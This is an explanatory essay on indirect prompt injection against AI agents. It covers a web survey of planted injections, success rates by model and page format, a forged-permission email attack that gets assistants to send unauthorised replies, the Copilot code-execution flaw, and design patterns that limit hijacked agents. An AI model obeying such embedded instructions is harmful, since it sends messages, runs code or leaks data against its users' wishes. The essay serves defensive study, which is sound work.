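Laboratory tests use attacks that researchers wrote or collected. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that people had already put on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 known phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page for every 124,000 addresses searched. Data from internet-scanning services brought the total to about 15,400 injections.

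Many of these injections came from website owners trying to keep AI programs away. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify AI bots, compared with about 1,500 meant to manipulate someone's reputation. Most were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Most were also invisible to human visitors.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, giving each model every page in four formats. The table shows how often a model followed the injection and how often it failed to give a usable answer.

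| Format given to the model | Followed the injection | Failed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a passage was hidden, such as its position in a comment or its invisible styling, so the model sees the instruction as ordinary page content. Some of the apparent resistance on the longer formats came from runs that failed because the pages were too long for the smaller models to read. Leaving out the failed runs would raise the attack success rate to only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so they explain little of the gap between formats on average. They could explain more of it for the small models, which failed most often and were also the easiest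 to attack.

Khodayari and colleagues conclude that page format mattered more than model size alone. I think they mattered more equally than that. Small models followed injections 4.2% of the time, seven times as often as medium-sized open models or closed models (both 0.6%). Large open models, at 1.2%, did worse than medium ones, so resistance didn't rise steadily with size. Page format is easier for a developer to change, though. Models failed to answer more often on every format that keeps the cues showing which text was hidden. The snapshot looks like the best compromise, since models followed injections as rarely as with full HTML and failed to answer in only 3.5% of runs.

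In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. Closed models flagged injections in 25.1% of runs and small models in 4.8%.

These low rates are weak evidence of how the models would hold up against a serious attacker. The search relied on known phrases, so it could find only the overt commands that newer models have learned to resist, and it would have missed a plausible request written in normal language. The test also ended with a summary and gave the models no tools to misuse.

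Attackers have also targeted working products. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company, which runs and protects websites, found scripts on its platform containing hidden instructions for the AI systems it uses to detect malicious code. The discovery doesn't establish that the instructions fooled any of the detectors. A more serious flaw affected GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Rehberger reported in 2025 that an injection could make Copilot run an attacker's code, and the flaw is now listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE-2025-53773). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, cite it as an example of the danger to products already in use.

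### Can a better model solve the problem?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave an agent open to attack. Suppose the travel agency's assistant handles refunds, and a customer's email says that the manager has approved one. The email makes a claim rather than giving a command, so the separation would not block it. The claim may be true, and an assistant that ignored such claims would turn away honest customers.

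If the assistant can't check the claim, it has the same information whether the approval is real or forged. Suppose it pays with probability q. It then pays forged claims with probability q and refuses genuine ones with probability 1 − q, so

forged claims paid + genuine claims refused = q + (1 − q) = 1.

Training can change q, but it can't reduce both errors at once. The same argument applies to any action that depends on a claim the agent can't verify.

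One test of this idea used an email assistant whose user had asked only for summaries. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote emails to get an assistant running on the same model to send a reply. With three independent series of up to 15 tries in each of 150 scenarios, it succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the emails it started from. Part of that rise comes from having more tries, but the attacker's first email succeeded 61.4% of the time, so better writing explains most of it. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

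Existing defences did poorly on this kind of email. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a classifier that detects injections, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling false claims of authority from neutral requests, where 0.5 is chance. Llama 3.3 70B sent unauthorised replies to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign, Meta's version trained to resist injections, replied to 88.2%. SecAlign also replied to more of the neutral emails (85.1% against 49.8%), so its training seems to have made it more likely to reply in general, rather than more susceptible to claims of authority.

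As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, the proof applies only when the agent can't tell the two situations apart, and developers can often give it a way to do so. An email program can check whether the user really sent a quoted message, and a booking system can record whether a manager approved a refund. The agent can also ask the user, though this interrupts them. Clearer instructions help too. In a separate test without an attacker, GPT-5.4 sent an unauthorised message to an outsider in 34% of scenarios, but in none after the user said that external messages needed approval. For GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 65% to 12%.

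Another reply is that a model needn't be perfect to be useful. In the browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded less than an eighth as often as those on Opus 4.8, even without safeguards, which makes the average attack much less profitable. The Decoder contrasts the Opus 5 results with OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two are compatible, since a rate can keep falling without reaching zero. Whether a small remaining rate is acceptable depends on how many attacks the agent meets and what each success lets the attacker do:

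expected harm = number of attacks × attack success rate × harm per success.

If the travel agency's assistant receives 500 malicious emails a year and 2% of them succeed, attackers would hijack it about ten times. Depending on how the agency built the assistant, those hijacks could produce ten misleading summaries or send the customer table to a stranger ten times.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

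In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that some injections will succeed. They require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to enforce this, which the table lists with the main thing the agent loses under each.

| Design | How it limits an attack | What the agent gives up |
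|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Answering questions about what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any untrusted text | Changing its plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details that don't fit the restricted answer |
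| Two models | One model has the tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads it but has no tools | Letting the model with the tools reason about the text itself |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, which then processes the untrusted text | Handling situations that the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Using details of the request in the reply |

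The first five mainly limit indirect injection, while the last limits direct injection. With a two-model design, the travel agency's assistant could ask the model without tools to find a customer's email address in a message and store it under a label. The model with tools would then tell the software to send a confirmation to whatever is stored there, without reading the message or the address. An instruction hidden in the message would never reach the model that can act on it.

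Fixing an agent's plan in advance protects its choice of actions better than the information those actions carry. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, a fixed plan prevents a hostile calendar entry from adding a second recipient, but the entry can still change what the email says. Code written in advance has the same limit.

These design patterns are also hardest to use where agents are most useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, and their patterns deliberately stop an agent from attempting arbitrary tasks. An assistant that sorts invoices loses little by giving only yes-or-no answers. A coding agent often has to read an error message and decide what to do next, so a fixed plan would prevent much of its work. Similarly, a refund assistant following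 a strict plan would ignore a manager's genuine approval if it arrived in an email.

Asking the user to confirm each sensitive action keeps more of that flexibility, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Confirmation therefore works best when the agent asks rarely and the software shows exactly what the agent is about to do.

Some limits have fewer drawbacks. Willison's post includes advice to restrict which outside addresses an agent can contact, monitor what it does, and keep passwords, cloud credentials and users' home folders out of its reach. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, lists giving systems only the access they need among the measures organisations have begun to adopt. Much like database permissions, these restrictions limit the damage an attacker can do, however they gained control.

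The travel agency could let a model without tools summarise incoming mail, have ordinary software send confirmations only to the address in the booking record, and require an employee to approve any refund above a set amount. A hostile email could still cause a false summary or a misleading refund request. The agency would also lose an assistant that can act on any reasonable request in the inbox, so its staff would have to handle unusual cases themselves.
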